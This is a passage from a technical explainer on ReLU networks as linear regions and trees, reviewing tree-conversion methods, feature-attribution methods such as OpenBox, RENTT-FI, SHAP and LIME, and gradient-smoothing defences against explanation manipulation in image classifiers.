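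A full tree for 32 units would have about 4.3 billion leaves, so pruning removes nearly all of it. The paper reports depths of 8 to 12 for the pruned trees, but these figures are the logarithm of the number of paths. They are therefore minimum depths, and an unbalanced tree can be much deeper. A tree with hundreds or thousands of linear leaves is also a long program, whatever its depth.

At the other extreme, one hidden unit was enough for the version of MountainCar in which acceleration can take any value. The resulting program has a single test, which Orfanos and Lelis simplified by hand to "accelerate left if the car is moving left, otherwise accelerate right". The simplified program scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original and a threshold of 90 for solving the task.

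Penalising large weights during training can drive some of them to zero, which can remove features from some of the tree's tests. This works best with one hidden layer, where each test uses a hidden unit's own weights. In later layers, a test's weights on the input features are sums over several earlier units, so sparse weights in the network do not guarantee sparse tests.

### Building only the branches that occur in the data

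RENTT, short for Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation, applies this kind of pruning before it builds the tree. Monke and colleagues start from a dataset and a trained network, and their algorithm works through the layers as follows:

1. Run the examples through the network and record which units of the current layer are on for each one.
2. Group the examples that have had the same activation pattern so far.
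3. Compute the next effective weight matrix once for each group, using the matrix from the previous layer.
4. Add the corresponding nodes to the tree. Each node stores its test, its partial activation pattern and the examples that reach it.

For regression, each leaf holds the local linear model. For classification, the program applies the network's final sigmoid or softmax to the leaf's linear function, so the leaf's output varies with the input unless the extra tests are added.

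If the toy network's dataset has three points, (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 3), the first two have the pattern (1, 1) and the third has (0, 1). RENTT would build the paths for these two patterns and omit the other two paths, even though they are also feasible.

Monke and colleagues converted networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units for most datasets, and layers of 64 and 32 for a large dataset on forest cover. These are the resulting tree sizes:

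| Dataset | Examples | Features | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 12 | 114 |
| Wine Quality | 178 | 13 | 12 | 68 |
| Diabetes (regression) | 442 | 10 | 12 | 201 |
| Diabetes (classification) | 768 | 8 | 12 | 169 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 8 | 12 | 159 |
| Forest Cover Type | 581,012 | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

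A full tree for 12 hidden units has 4,095 tests and 4,096 leaves, so the trees for the small networks are at most a twentieth of that size. More data does not always produce a larger tree. California Housing has twelve times as many examples as Car Evaluation, but its tree has less than half as many nodes.

The forest tree has about 13 nodes for every example in the dataset. Every leaf contains at least one example, so the tree has at most 581,012 leaves. If every test separated some of the examples that reached it, the tree would have fewer than 1.17 million nodes. At least 85% of the nodes must therefore be tests that give the same result for every example that reaches them.

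Trees converted from networks trained on simple functions also contain such one-way tests. Monke and colleagues trained a network on the absolute value of x, which a tree can compute with one test and two leaves. RENTT converted the network into a tree with 39 nodes. For a linear function of three features, which needs no tests, the tree had 48 nodes. The algorithm reproduces the network's units, including those that the task does not need.

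### Runtime and memory

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on the Iris, diabetes classification and car datasets. For each network size, they trained ten networks and evaluated each five times on different samples of the data. Using only the larger networks, they then fitted power laws a·x^b, where x is the number of hidden units.

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime exponent | 1.3–1.5 | 18.9–19.0 |
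| Memory exponent | 1.7–1.9 | 8.6–8.7 |
| Extrapolated runtime at 10,000 units | 3–30 minutes | about 6·10^49 years |
| Extrapolated memory at 10,000 units | 31–630 GB | 2–4·10^23 GB |

RENTT was clearly faster at the sizes both methods could handle. EC-DT ran out of the workstation's 96 GB of memory at fairly small sizes. The figures for 10,000 units are much less certain because they come from extending the fitted curves far beyond the measurements.

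A power law is probably the wrong kind of curve for EC-DT, because a full tree doubles in size with each additional unit. On the logarithmic scales used for the fit, the curve 2^x has a slope of x·ln 2, which reaches 19 at about 27 units and keeps rising. If EC-DT builds the full tree, the extrapolation greatly understates the computation it needs, since 2^10,000 is about 10^3,010.

RENTT's exponents are low because a dataset of S examples can occupy at most S nodes at each level, and there is one level per unit, so the number of nodes cannot grow faster than linearly with the number of units. The rest of the growth presumably comes from larger matrices. But the fitted curves leave out S, and the three datasets have only 150, 768 and 1,728 examples, so the estimate of 31 to 630 GB applies to small datasets. For a network of 10,000 units, the forest data could occupy up to 5.8 billion nodes.

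### What "exact" means

Monke and colleagues describe RENTT's trees as exact. In their experiments, the tree and the network had the same error or accuracy on every dataset, up to rounding. Rounding can send an input that lies almost on a boundary down the wrong branch, but the output hardly changes because the linear functions on the two sides agree at the boundary.

The agreement on test data is limited evidence of agreement on new inputs, because the trees included the patterns of both the training and the test examples. RENTT guarantees a match only on those patterns, and a new input may have a different one. In the toy example with three data points, the input (3, 3) has the pattern (1, 0), and the network outputs −1. The tree tests the second unit on that path but has no branch for "off", so it returns nothing.

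Deleting tests that never separate the data shrinks the tree but can change its output. In this example, only the root test would remain, and the input (3, 3) would reach the leaf −x1 − 2x2 + 7 and get −2 instead of −1. These one-way tests are useful because they show when an input has left the known regions.

RENTT can add the missing branch when such an input arrives, but it needs the original network to compute the new weights. The network must then stay in memory, so the tree records the regions visited so far but does not replace the network. New patterns are not necessarily rare. In Lee and Jaakkola's LCN for Bace, about 8% of the test molecules had one.

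Pruning by linear programming avoids this problem because it removes only branches that no input can reach. Monke and colleagues mention pruning impossible patterns as an alternative that would stay exact for unseen data but take more time and memory. With many features, this method can keep far more patterns than occur in the data. For example, the first layer of the forest network has 64 units and 54 inputs. If the weights are in general position and the inputs can be any real numbers, nearly all of its 2^64 patterns (about 18 billion billion) are feasible. Linear programming would keep every feasible pattern, although at most a few hundred thousand occur in the data.

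Restricting the inputs to their legal ranges adds a few inequalities to each linear program and can remove some of these branches. For example, if a feature only takes values from 0 to 1, no input can reach a region that requires it to be negative. But some legal combinations of values may never occur in practice, and linear programming alone cannot detect them.

The right choice depends on the tree's purpose. A proof that a controller is safe has to cover every state the system might enter, so Chang and colleagues could not use a tree built from observed patterns. A tree used only to examine a network's predictions for an existing dataset can leave out regions that contain none of its examples without losing anything. RENTT's trees also record how many examples reach each region, which could help find regions where the network had little training data.

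### Convolutional and recurrent networks

The conversion also works for other networks whose operations are piecewise linear. A convolutional network, for example, slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. Monke and colleagues write this operation as multiplication by one large matrix that repeats the filter's weights and has zeros everywhere else. The rest of the conversion is unchanged.

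The tree has one level for each position of each filter. A 3 by 3 filter on a 28 by 28 pixel image has 26·26 = 676 positions, so it adds 676 levels. The positions share weights, but each has its own on-or-off state.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, requires comparisons between values instead of on-or-off tests. Monke and colleagues compare every pair of values in a window, which takes six tests for a window of four values. Pooling the 676 values in 2-by-2 windows would add 169·6 = 1,014 tests to a path. Since only the largest value matters, comparing the largest value so far with the next one would take only three tests per window, or 507 in total.

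A recurrent network passes its hidden state from one step of a sequence to the next. The conversion unrolls these steps into one long feed-forward network whose input is the entire sequence. The weights are the same at every step, but a unit can be on at one step and off at the next, so the tree needs a separate test for each unit at each step. Ten units and a sequence of 100 steps give 1,000 levels. The tree also works only for sequences of a fixed length.

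For these architectures, Monke and colleagues provide the mathematics but no working converter. Their software handles only fully connected networks.

Networks that multiply the outputs of two layers need a different kind of tree. Villani and McBurney consider this case because long short-term memory networks, a common type of recurrent network, contain such products. Under a fixed activation pattern, the two outputs are affine and their product is generally quadratic, so the leaves are no longer linear. If another ReLU follows, its boundary is generally curved, so the corresponding test is no longer oblique.

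### Activations without linear pieces

Conversion to a tree with finitely many linear leaves is only approximate when the hidden units use a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent or softplus. The slope of these functions changes continuously, so fixing a finite number of states does not make the network affine. A smooth function after the last layer does not prevent an exact conversion, because the program can apply it to the leaf's value.

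Monke and colleagues suggest replacing each smooth activation with a piecewise linear one that has r pieces. Each node then has r branches instead of two, and a network of n units has r^n conceivable activation patterns.

Ten straight segments of width 1, joined at points on the curve, approximate softplus with β = 1 between −5 and 5 with an error of at most 1/32, or about 0.03. But a network of 12 units then has 10^12 conceivable patterns, compared with 4,096 for ReLU. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many pieces and raises the number of patterns to 10^24. Errors in early units also shift the tests of later ones, so the final output can have a larger error than any single activation.

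## Using the linear model of a region as an explanation

Inside a linear region, the local linear model computes exactly what the network computes, so a person can read its weights as an explanation of the prediction. Several methods rely on this. The weights are exact, but a feature's "importance" has more than one meaning, and the weights apply only inside that region, which may be very small.

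### Effect and contribution

At the input (1, 1), both units of the toy network are on, so f is −x1 − 2x2 + 7 and the output is 4. The effect of a feature is its weight, the change in output per unit increase in the feature. The effects are −1 for x1 and −2 for x2. The contribution of a feature is its weight times its value. Both features equal 1, so the contributions are also −1 and −2. Adding them to the intercept of 7 gives the output of 4.

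Effects and contributions usually differ. The input (3, 0) lies in the same region and also gives an output of 4. The effects are still −1 and −2, but the contributions are −3 and 0. Monke and colleagues report both and point out that "feature importance" can mean either.

Multiplying a weight by a feature's value compares the feature with a baseline of zero, and a different baseline gives different contributions. If the average input were (2, 0.5), the contributions at (1, 1) relative to that average would be −1·(1 − 2) = 1 for x1 and −2·(1 − 0.5) = −1 for x2. The contribution of x1 changes sign even though the network and the input stay the same.

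*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) demonstrates the problem with two equivalent networks for MNIST digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. The gradients were identical, but the gradient times the input was not. A pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing, whatever its weights, and the pixels with that value are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes in the second.

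Setting a feature to zero may also move the input into a different region. At (0, 3), the toy network has weights −4 and 1 and intercept 4, so x2 contributes 3 to the output of 7. But setting x2 to zero leaves the output at 7 instead of lowering it by 3, because (0, 0) lies in a different region with different weights.

### One linear classifier per region

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which turns a trained classifier into a list of linear ones. OpenBox finds the activation pattern of each training example and, if the pattern is new, adds the region's linear model and inequalities to the list. Its running time is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. RENTT later grouped examples in much the same way, but arranged the results in a tree.

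OpenBox uses the weights of the local linear model to explain the choice of class within a region, and the weights of the region's boundaries to explain why the input belongs to that region. It removes redundant boundaries first. For the toy network at (1, 1), the local weights are (−1, −2) and the boundaries have weights (1, −1) and (0, −3). One path through the linear-leaf tree gives the same information.

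Chu and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 pixel images of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another coats from pullovers. Each had ten hidden units and therefore 1,024 conceivable patterns of unit states, of which 78 occurred for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues attribute the low counts to later units depending on earlier ones. That cannot be the whole reason, because the eight units in the first layer can generally produce all 256 combinations of states if the 784 pixels can take any value. The images must therefore occupy only a small share of the regions.

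They compared OpenBox with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on 600 test images per task. LIME makes many altered versions of an input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs. The simple model's predictions differed from the network's, especially for coats and pullovers, and some were below 0 or above 1. OpenBox necessarily matched the network on every image because it takes its linear models directly from the network.

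In a second test, Chu and colleagues checked whether similar images got similar explanations. For each image and its nearest neighbour, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. OpenBox scored higher than LIME throughout, and scored 1 for about half of the images. The rest therefore had a different local linear model from their nearest neighbour, even in networks with only ten hidden units.

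Exact weights can still be hard to interpret. When Chu and colleagues displayed them as images, the weights for boots clearly highlighted the ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, the network was more accurate than logistic regression (86.8% against 83.9% on test images), but its weights looked cluttered. Training with non-negative and sparse weights hardly changed accuracy (86.7%) and produced much clearer images, which highlighted the coat's collar and the pullover's shoulders. For boots and bags, the same training reduced the number of patterns from 78 to 3. The researchers judged clarity by eye, using the region that contained the most images.

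### Summarising many regions

To understand the whole network, a person needs some summary of its regions. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, by Sudjianto and colleagues, presents Aletheia, a Python toolkit for producing such summaries. It can plot many local linear models together, drawing each as a line across the features, so that a user can see where their weights agree. It also measures how large the regions are, how similar their weights are, and how well each local linear model extrapolates beyond its region.

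Aletheia can simplify a network by merging regions, so that one linear model replaces several. Unless the original models are identical, the merged model is an approximation and can hide a feature's effect. In the toy network, x2 has weight −2 in the region of (1, 1) and weight 1 in the region of (1, 0). A single linear model for both regions could give x2 a weight near zero, even though x2 affects the output in both.

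Another option is to train a network that has fewer regions. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) does this by encouraging sparse weights. On the two-feature CoCircles dataset, the resulting network had a little over ten non-trivial local linear models. On its own scale, the paper gives such networks four stars for local interpretability but only two and a half for global interpretability.

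RENTT-FI, the feature importance method that Monke and colleagues base on their trees, keeps the regions separate and averages over them:

1. For each example, multiply the weights of its local linear model by the feature values.
2. Within each region, average the absolute contributions of the examples.
3. Average the results over all the regions that contain examples, giving every region the same weight.

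The sign of each feature's average contribution is calculated separately from the size.

The third step makes a region with one example count as much as a region with thousands. Suppose 99 examples lie close to (1, 1) and one lies at (1, 2.5), where the toy network has the pattern (0, 1) and weights (−4, 1). The absolute contributions of x1 and x2 are about 1 and 2 in the first region and 4 and 2.5 in the second. The global scores are (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 for x1 and (2 + 2.5)/2 = 2.25 for x2, so x1 appears more important. An average over the 100 examples would give about 1.03 for x1 and 2.01 for x2.

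The global scores also depend on hidden units that don't affect the output. For example, adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero whose boundary splits the 99 examples into two groups results in three regions. The scores become (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 for x1 and (2 + 2 + 2.5)/3 ≈ 2.17 for x2, which reverses the ranking even though the network still computes the same function.

Monke and colleagues compared these scores with Shapley Effects and SAGE, two other global methods. They measured agreement between rankings with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no systematic agreement. They found an α above 0.75 on five of the eight datasets, between 0.1 and 0.2 on California Housing, 0.005 on Car Evaluation, and about −0.4 on Forest Cover Type.

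Some of this disagreement comes from the treatment of negative scores. Ranking the published scores for California Housing and Car Evaluation by signed value, which treats large negative scores as least important, reproduces the reported α. On Car Evaluation, safety has a score of −3.47, the third largest in absolute value, but comes last in this ranking. Ranking by absolute value instead raises the agreement with Shapley Effects from 0.005 to about 0.42.

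### Why RENTT-FI disagrees with LIME, SHAP and BreakDown

Monke and colleagues call their scores "ground truth" and use them to test LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, three methods for explaining individual predictions. BreakDown starts from the average prediction for a set of background examples, then sets one feature at a time to its value in the input being explained and records how the average changes. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) approximates the average of such changes over all orders of the features.

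These definitions can conflict, as the toy network shows. We explain its output of 4 at (1, 1), using (0, 3), where the output is 7, as the only background example. Changing x1 first lowers the output from 7 to 3, and changing x2 then raises it to 4. In the other order, x2 lowers the output to 5 and x1 lowers it to 4. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −2.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, while RENTT-FI gives −1 and −2. Both pairs add up to the change from 7 to 4, but they rank the features in opposite orders. This is because SHAP's average includes the steeper effect of x1 in the region of (0, 1), whereas RENTT-FI uses only the weights at (1, 1).

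Even with a single feature, the choice of baseline can make a large difference. For the network that Monke and colleagues trained to compute the absolute value of x, the intercept is 0 in RENTT-FI and 0.5 in SHAP and BreakDown. At x = 0.2, the contribution of x is therefore 0.2 in RENTT-FI and −0.3 in the other two. In all three methods, the intercept and the contribution add up to the correct output. The reported relative error between RENTT-FI and SHAP is still 199%, because Monke and colleagues chose not to correct for the intercept, which they regard as part of each method.

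On classification data, the relative errors between RENTT-FI and the other local methods range from 1,696% to 10,379%, partly because the methods' values differ in scale. RENTT-FI explains the scores before the final sigmoid or softmax, which can be of any size, while the other methods seem to explain probabilities, since their values are small. The errors also depend on the choice of denominator. The paper defines relative error as the error divided by the average size of both methods' values, but its figures do not fit that definition. On Car Evaluation, the difference between SHAP and RENTT-FI is 5.93, so a relative error of 10,379% implies a denominator of 0.057, which is about the size of the SHAP values alone.

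RENTT-FI is therefore ground truth only for how the local linear model gets from a baseline of zero to its output. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can favour a researcher's preferred meaning of importance. RENTT-FI is also faster, taking 0.02 to 0.04 seconds on datasets where LIME took 13 to 28 seconds and SHAP took 74 to 198. For a single prediction, however, one backward pass through the network gives the same weights without a tree.

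### Different explanations for equivalent models

Monke and colleagues also applied each method to a network and to its equivalent tree. These are the relative errors between the two sets of explanations:

| Dataset | Task | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | regression | 12% | 22% | 0.0001% |
| California Housing | regression | 38% | 52% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 2 classes | 14% | 26% | 0.0005% |
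| Iris | 3 classes | 248% | 270% | 226% |
| Wine Quality | 3 classes | 150% | 249% | 225% |
| Car Evaluation | 4 classes | 277% | 274% | 278% |

They conclude that the methods depend on how a model is implemented. But LIME, SHAP and BreakDown only use a model's outputs. If two models give the same outputs for the same inputs, and the random samples are the same, the explanations must be the same, so something else must have differed in the experiment.

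Random sampling may explain the moderate errors for LIME and SHAP, but it is unlikely to explain errors above 200% in BreakDown, which gave almost identical results for the two-class diabetes data. Missing branches are another possible explanation, because these methods run the model on artificial combinations of feature values, while RENTT's trees only cover patterns from the dataset. But Shapley Effects and SAGE differed by only 4 to 12% between network and tree on Iris, Wine Quality and Car Evaluation.

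The tree might also have returned raw scores where the network returned probabilities. If so, the gap between their explanations should be about as large as the raw scores. On Car Evaluation, RENTT-FI's contributions, which use raw scores, differed from the other methods' values by about 5.9, but the explanations of the network and the tree differed by only 0.16 to 0.20.

The errors above 200% occur only on datasets with more than two classes. All three local methods ran through the same software package, dalex, while the global methods used different code. A likely cause is that the package explained one class for the network and another for the tree. Monke and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suggest that classification boundaries may be hard for the methods, or that small average scores may inflate the relative error. Whatever the cause, these results are not good evidence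 that LIME, SHAP or BreakDown depends on a model's internal structure.

### How far an explanation reaches

Hanin and Rolnick's measurements on MNIST networks showed that a local linear model may stop applying after a tiny change to the input. An explanation that changes so easily is of little use for predicting the effect of a realistic change in a feature.

One reply is that the range over which the weights apply is known. At (1, 1) in the toy network, the first unit's boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away and the second unit's is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 away. The weights −1 and −2 therefore apply to every input within the smaller distance, which a program can report along with the weights. This distance is a lower bound on the range, because neighbouring regions can share a local linear model.

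Networks can also be trained to have larger regions. The training objective used by Lee and colleagues includes a smooth relaxation of the distance to the nearest boundary, so that the derivatives remain stable over a larger area around each example. They developed this relaxation and new perturbation algorithms to make the method practical for networks of realistic size.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses a similar idea to protect classifiers against small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Inside a region the classifier is linear, so the distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate. If the toy network predicts "yes" when f ≥ 0, the line f = 0 is 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 away from (1, 1). But the calculation only holds inside the region, whose edge is 0.71 away, so it only guarantees the class for changes of up to 0.71. The training method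 therefore pushes both the decision boundary and the region's edges away from the training points. It acts on several of the closest boundaries at once, because there may be another just behind the closest one.

In the paper's example, an ordinarily trained network with one hidden layer of 100 units had regions too small to give useful guarantees for 128 points in a plane. Training for larger regions helps only if the network can be retrained, and the new network may compute a different function, so its explanations do not apply to the old one. For an existing network, the remaining options are to report the distance or to smooth the gradients over nearby inputs, though smoothing makes the explanation inexact.

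### Explaining a choice between classes

A classifier with several classes usually computes a score s_i for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The probability of class i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. This holds even if the number varies with the input, but then the gradients of the scores change, and so do explanations based on them.

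For example, suppose a network with the toy network's hidden units has two classes, with scores f = a2 − a1 and 0. At (1, 1), the scores are 4 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 98.2%. Adding a1 to both scores gives a2 and a1, which are 5 and 1 at this input. This doesn't change the probabilities at any input, but it changes the first class's weights at (1, 1) from (−1, −2) to (0, −3), so x1 no longer seems to matter.

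Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to every class score can alter the gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's probabilities. They interpret the scores as unnormalised log-densities, so the gradients describe an implicit model of what inputs in each class look like. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine this shared function.

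*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a large image classifier. After a change to the network that did not affect its probabilities, heatmaps based on the pre-softmax scores tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on the probabilities stayed the same.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains that using the gradients of the probabilities avoids the problem. However, these gradients are not constant within a region. In the two-class example, the gradient of the first class's probability is about (−0.018, −0.035) at (1, 1). At (0, 0), in the same region, it is about a twentieth as large because the network is more certain there.

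The difference between two class scores is a better choice for a ReLU network. Any term the two scores share cancels, so both versions of the example give (−1, −2). The difference is linear within each region, and it is positive exactly when the first class is more likely than the second. It explains why the network scores one class above one other, so with ten classes a full explanation of a prediction needs nine comparisons.

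OpenBox and RENTT-FI both report weights for individual class scores, so this objection applies to both when a network has a softmax output. Two networks with identical probabilities for every input can get different RENTT-FI scores. RENTT-FI therefore depends on the implementation by the same standard that Monke and colleagues, who proposed it, apply to LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. Subtracting one class's weights from another's before calculating the contributions would remove this particular dependence.

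## What smoothing does to gradient explanations and to tree-like outputs

Softplus, which makes locally constant networks trainable, can also smooth the gradient of an existing ReLU network. Smoothed gradients are harder to manipulate and sometimes predict the effects of larger changes better, but they no longer give the exact local linear model. Smoothness is a different problem when a network has to reproduce a decision tree, because the tree's output jumps. A shallow ReLU network can easily match the tree's decisions by thresholding its own output, but its weights would have to grow without limit to reproduce the jumps.

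### From a jump to a gradual change

When a unit of a ReLU network switches, the gradient jumps. With softplus, the unit's gate s changes gradually with z, at the rate β·s·(1 − s), which is the second derivative of softplus. This rate peaks at β/4 when z = 0 and s = 1/2. A smaller β lowers this maximum, so the gradient changes more slowly.

In the toy network with x1 fixed at 10, the first unit is fully on. As x2 rises past 8/3, the second unit switches off and the weight of x2 in f jumps from −2 to 1. With softplus, this weight is close to 1 − 3·s2, where s2 is the second unit's gate. For β = 1, it rises from −1.64 at x2 = 2 to 0.64 at x2 = 3.33. For β = 10, the same rise occurs between x2 = 2.6 and x2 = 2.73.

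### Changing the explanation but not the output

When gradients change abruptly, two nearly identical inputs can have very different explanations. In the toy network, the inputs (0.02, 0.99) and (0.01, 1.04) are 0.05 apart, and the output is 5 at both. The first unit's boundary runs between them, so the weights change from (−1, −2) at the first input to (−4, 1) at the second, and the weight of x2 changes sign.

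Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, exploited this in image classifiers. They took two random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered one until its explanation matched the other's. To do this, they used gradient descent on the pixels to minimise the distance to the target explanation plus a penalty for changing the network's output. In one example, the explanation of a dog picture became that of a cat. In another, it became an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

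They repeated the attack on a VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes importance scores backwards through the layers. The network's predicted class never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The altered images closely resembled the originals. Attacks on three other architectures gave comparable results.

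Running this attack directly on a ReLU network would fail for the same reason that training a hard LCN fails. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore attacked a copy of the network with softplus units. For most explanation methods, they raised the softplus parameter β from 10 to 100 during the attack. They then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.

A manipulated gradient still gives the correct weights for the region containing the altered image. The attack works because regions with unusual weights lie very close to ordinary images, as the short distances to region boundaries would suggest.

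### The curvature bound

The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In a ReLU network, this surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. In the toy network, the line f = 5 has a sharp corner at (0, 1), where the two neighbouring inputs get their different weights. The principal curvatures measure how quickly the perpendicular direction turns as a point moves along the surface, and at a crease the curvature is infinite.

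Dombrowski and colleagues prove that in a softplus network, moving a distance d along the surface changes the gradient's direction by at most

β·C·d,

where C depends on the network's weights. They scale the gradient to length 1 and assume that its original length never falls below some fixed positive value nearby. With C held fixed, reducing β from 10 to 1 makes the bound ten times smaller.

The bound has limits. Two similar images can be far apart along a curved surface, so d may be much larger than the visible difference between them. C involves products of the sizes of the weight matrices and can be enormous in a deep network. The theorem also covers only the gradient, not methods such as LRP.

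The proposed defence, β-smoothing, uses the ReLU network to make predictions and a softplus copy, with β around 1, to explain them. For the two neighbouring toy inputs, the copy's weights are (−2.48, −0.52) and (−2.52, −0.48), so the explanations are almost the same. In the image experiments, lowering β on a manipulated image restored the original explanation for all six methods.

Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, using β = 0.8, and had much less success. But five of the six attacks on smoothed methods ran for 500 steps or fewer, while five of the six attacks on unsmoothed methods ran for 1,500. Smoothed explanations may take fewer steps to attack, but a defence should be tested against attacks at least as long as those it is meant to stop.

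### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients, without changing the network. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a network with a single unit, averaging over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient.

The first unit of the toy network shows why. At (0, 0), z1 is 1 and the gradient of a1 is (1, −1). Suppose the noise added to z1 follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and has a sigmoid as its cumulative distribution function. If the distribution's scale is 1, the unit stays on 73.1% of the time and otherwise has zero gradient. The average gradient is therefore 0.731·(1, −1), the same as with softplus and β = 1. The logistic noise that matches softplus for a given β is close to normal noise with a standard deviation of about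 1.7/β, so a smaller β means averaging over a wider neighbourhood.

In deeper networks, SmoothGrad's noise affects many units together, and the method differs from softplus smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods still produced similar-looking explanations and gave comparable protection against manipulation. Softplus smoothing requires less computation because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy sample, typically 10 to 50.

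### Training a smoother network

Another approach is to make the network itself less curved, so that its true gradient is already smooth. Simply using softplus with a small β causes trouble in deep networks, because softplus maps 0 to ln 2/β instead of 0. Starting from 0, n applications give ln(n + 1)/β, so 50 applications give 3.9 for β = 1 and 39 for β = 0.1.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) corrects this with centred softplus, which subtracts the value at 0:

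(1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)) − ln 2/β

With centring, zero stays at zero through any number of layers. The method trains β and penalises large values, so that training balances curvature against fit. As β approaches 0, centred softplus approaches the linear function z/2, so a network whose β values all went to zero could represent only linear functions.

The explanation and the prediction now come from the same network, which avoids the mismatch in β-smoothing. But this network has to be trained from scratch, and it is no longer piecewise linear, so it has no exact local linear models and no equivalent linear-leaf tree.

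### Softening only the backward pass

In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) proposes a smaller change. The forward pass uses ordinary ReLUs, so every prediction and every z stays the same. In the backward pass, a sigmoid of z/0.3 (β ≈ 3.3) replaces each on-or-off gate. Units that are barely on therefore contribute less than in the true gradient, and units that are barely off, which the true gradient ignores, also contribute. Satkiewicz calls the resulting vector an excitation pullback. Max pooling is softened in a similar way, so values just below the maximum also receive part of the backward signal.

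At (0, 0) in the toy network, the first gate becomes 0.966 and the pullback is about (−1.10, −1.90), compared with the true gradient of (−1, −2).

Satkiewicz bases the method on a more ambitious theory, suggesting that a trained network approximates a simpler linear model whose features are paths through the network. On this view, each input has a stable set of important paths that emerges early in training, and the hard gates add noise to that set.

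The 2025 experiments offer little evidence for this. They used three networks pretrained on ImageNet and one image from each of five classes. Satkiewicz changed each image in steps along the pullback for a chosen class, and visible features of that class appeared. Ordinary gradients produced barely discernible features. Replacing the setting of 0.3 with values between 0.15 and 0.5 also worked well. But a feature can be recognisable without the network relying on it, and a test on trained networks cannot show what happened early in training. The method also worked less well with a newer set of weights for one of the same architectures.

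### More faithful, or only cleaner

An explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable but useless, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. Whether a smoothed gradient is more faithful than the exact gradient depends on the size of the input change whose effect it should predict. If the change stays within one linear region, the exact gradient predicts its effect without error, so smoothing cannot improve the prediction.

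Smoothing can help the gradient describe the effect of larger input changes. Starting from (0, 0) in the toy network, raising x1 by 2 lowers the output from 7 to 5, and lowering x1 by 2 raises it to 12. The exact weight of −1 predicts the first change correctly, but for the second it predicts an increase of 2 instead of 5. The straight line through the two outcomes has a slope of −1.75. The softplus gradient at (0, 0) with β = 1 is (−1.81, −1.19), so its weight for x1 is close to that slope.

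If the noise in SmoothGrad is normally distributed, the average gradient is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the network's outputs on the noisy inputs. SmoothGrad is therefore suited to explaining the network's behaviour across a neighbourhood of a given size, while the exact gradient is suited to explaining it within one linear region.

Satkiewicz later retitled the paper *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* and added numerical tests. The table below gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images on a VGG network and on PVT, an image transformer. Infidelity is the squared error from using an explanation to predict how the output responds to changes in the image. Faithfulness correlation compares the total importance of randomly chosen pixels with the effect of replacing them. Monotonicity correlation measures whether more important pixels have larger effects. Maximum sensitivity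 measures how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. Lower values are better for infidelity and sensitivity, and higher values are better for the correlations.

| Network | Method | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Gradient | 100.1 | 0.457 | 0.316 | 0.898 |
| VGG | SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.513 | 0.385 | 0.781 |
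| VGG | Soft backward pass | 16.3 | 0.606 | 0.375 | 0.212 |
| PVT | Gradient | 8.9 | 0.105 | 0.185 | 1.034 |
| PVT | SmoothGrad | 8.8 | 0.096 | 0.280 | 0.569 |
| PVT | Soft backward pass | 6.3 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 1.066 |

The VGG results are good evidence that softened gradients predict the effects of sizeable changes better, rather than just looking cleaner. The rise in faithfulness correlation from 0.457 to 0.606 is more convincing than the sixfold drop in infidelity, because infidelity depends partly on the overall size of an explanation.

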